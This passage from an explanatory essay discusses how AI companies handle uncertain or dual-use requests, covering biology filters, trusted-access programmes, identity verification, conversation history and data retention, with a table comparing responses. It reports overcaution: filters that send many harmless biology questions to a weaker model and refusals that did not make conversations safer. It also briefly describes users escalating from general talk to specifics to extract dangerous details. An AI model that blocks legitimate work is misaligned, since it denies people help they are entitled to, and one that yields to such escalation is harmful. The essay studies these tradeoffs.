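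Access in biology depends even more on institutions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic expected the filters to catch many harmless questions but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. This is the most extreme case of setting the threshold for blocking by how much harm a mistake could do. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had loosened the filters. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers fuller access.

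OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for vetted organisations, which must describe themselves and what they plan to do. OpenAI also requires organisational approval before developers can build on GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of that model for defensive work, and Anthropic has said that rare-disease projects may be eligible for exemptions from its biology filters. But a retired virologist, or a parent reading about a child's rare disease, may have no organisation to apply through.

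Verification doesn't stop approved users from misusing a model or passing its answers on, but the company would know whose account was used, which may deter some of them.

### Looking at what the person wrote before

A system that considers only the latest message may miss where a conversation is going. Yuan and colleagues note that people with harmful goals often give a legitimate-sounding reason, start with general discussion and then press for specifics.

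Refusing at the start doesn't guarantee that the rest of the conversation will be safe. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful, on average, as those that began with a useful answer. The simulated users were honest, so someone deliberately pushing for dangerous details might have got more of them.

An account's earlier conversations may also help. They would help a system tell apart the novelist and the fraudster who both asked about bank scams, unless the fraudster opened a new account. Zheng and colleagues' simulated users had no earlier conversations, so the results don't show how much these would help.

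Using this evidence means keeping it, and sometimes having people read it. Anthropic generally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data, and by default people review the conversations its software flags. Conversations about security work are particularly sensitive because they may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a store of them would be valuable to an attacker.

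OpenAI met resistance in late October 2026 when it began telling members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, including the models' safeguards, even if members had chosen not to share it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that some users feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, the company's safety lead, said that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent misuse.

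Some organisations already exempt from Anthropic's data retention can keep that exemption when they join the programme, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. An independent researcher therefore has to give up more privacy for a lower level of access.

### Which doubts can each response settle?

A system may be unsure what the words of a request mean, what an honest person wants the answer for, or whether the person is lying. Different alternatives to guessing help with different doubts.

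| Response | Unclear words | Honest person, unclear purpose | Deceptive person | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the answer | Little help | Often gives enough | Reduces the harm | Some people need the missing details |
| Ask | Helps | Helps | Little help if they are prepared | Takes time |
| List the readings | Helps | Helps if every answer is safe | No help | Clutter |
| Verify identity | No help | Helps if identity suggests the purpose | Helps if credentials are hard to fake | Excludes people without institutions |
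| Check history | Often helps | Often helps | Little help with a new account | Loss of privacy |

Which response to try first depends on whether a safe answer would give an honest person what they need. The woman who asks about her father's email can be helped this way. The chatbot may have to ask whose account it is, but it can then explain the next-of-kin procedure without checking her identity or reading her old conversations. An engineer who has to test a power grid against a realistic attack needs more than a safe answer. Since anyone could claim to be that engineer, the company has to verify the claim, and it has reason to monitor how the engineer then uses the model.
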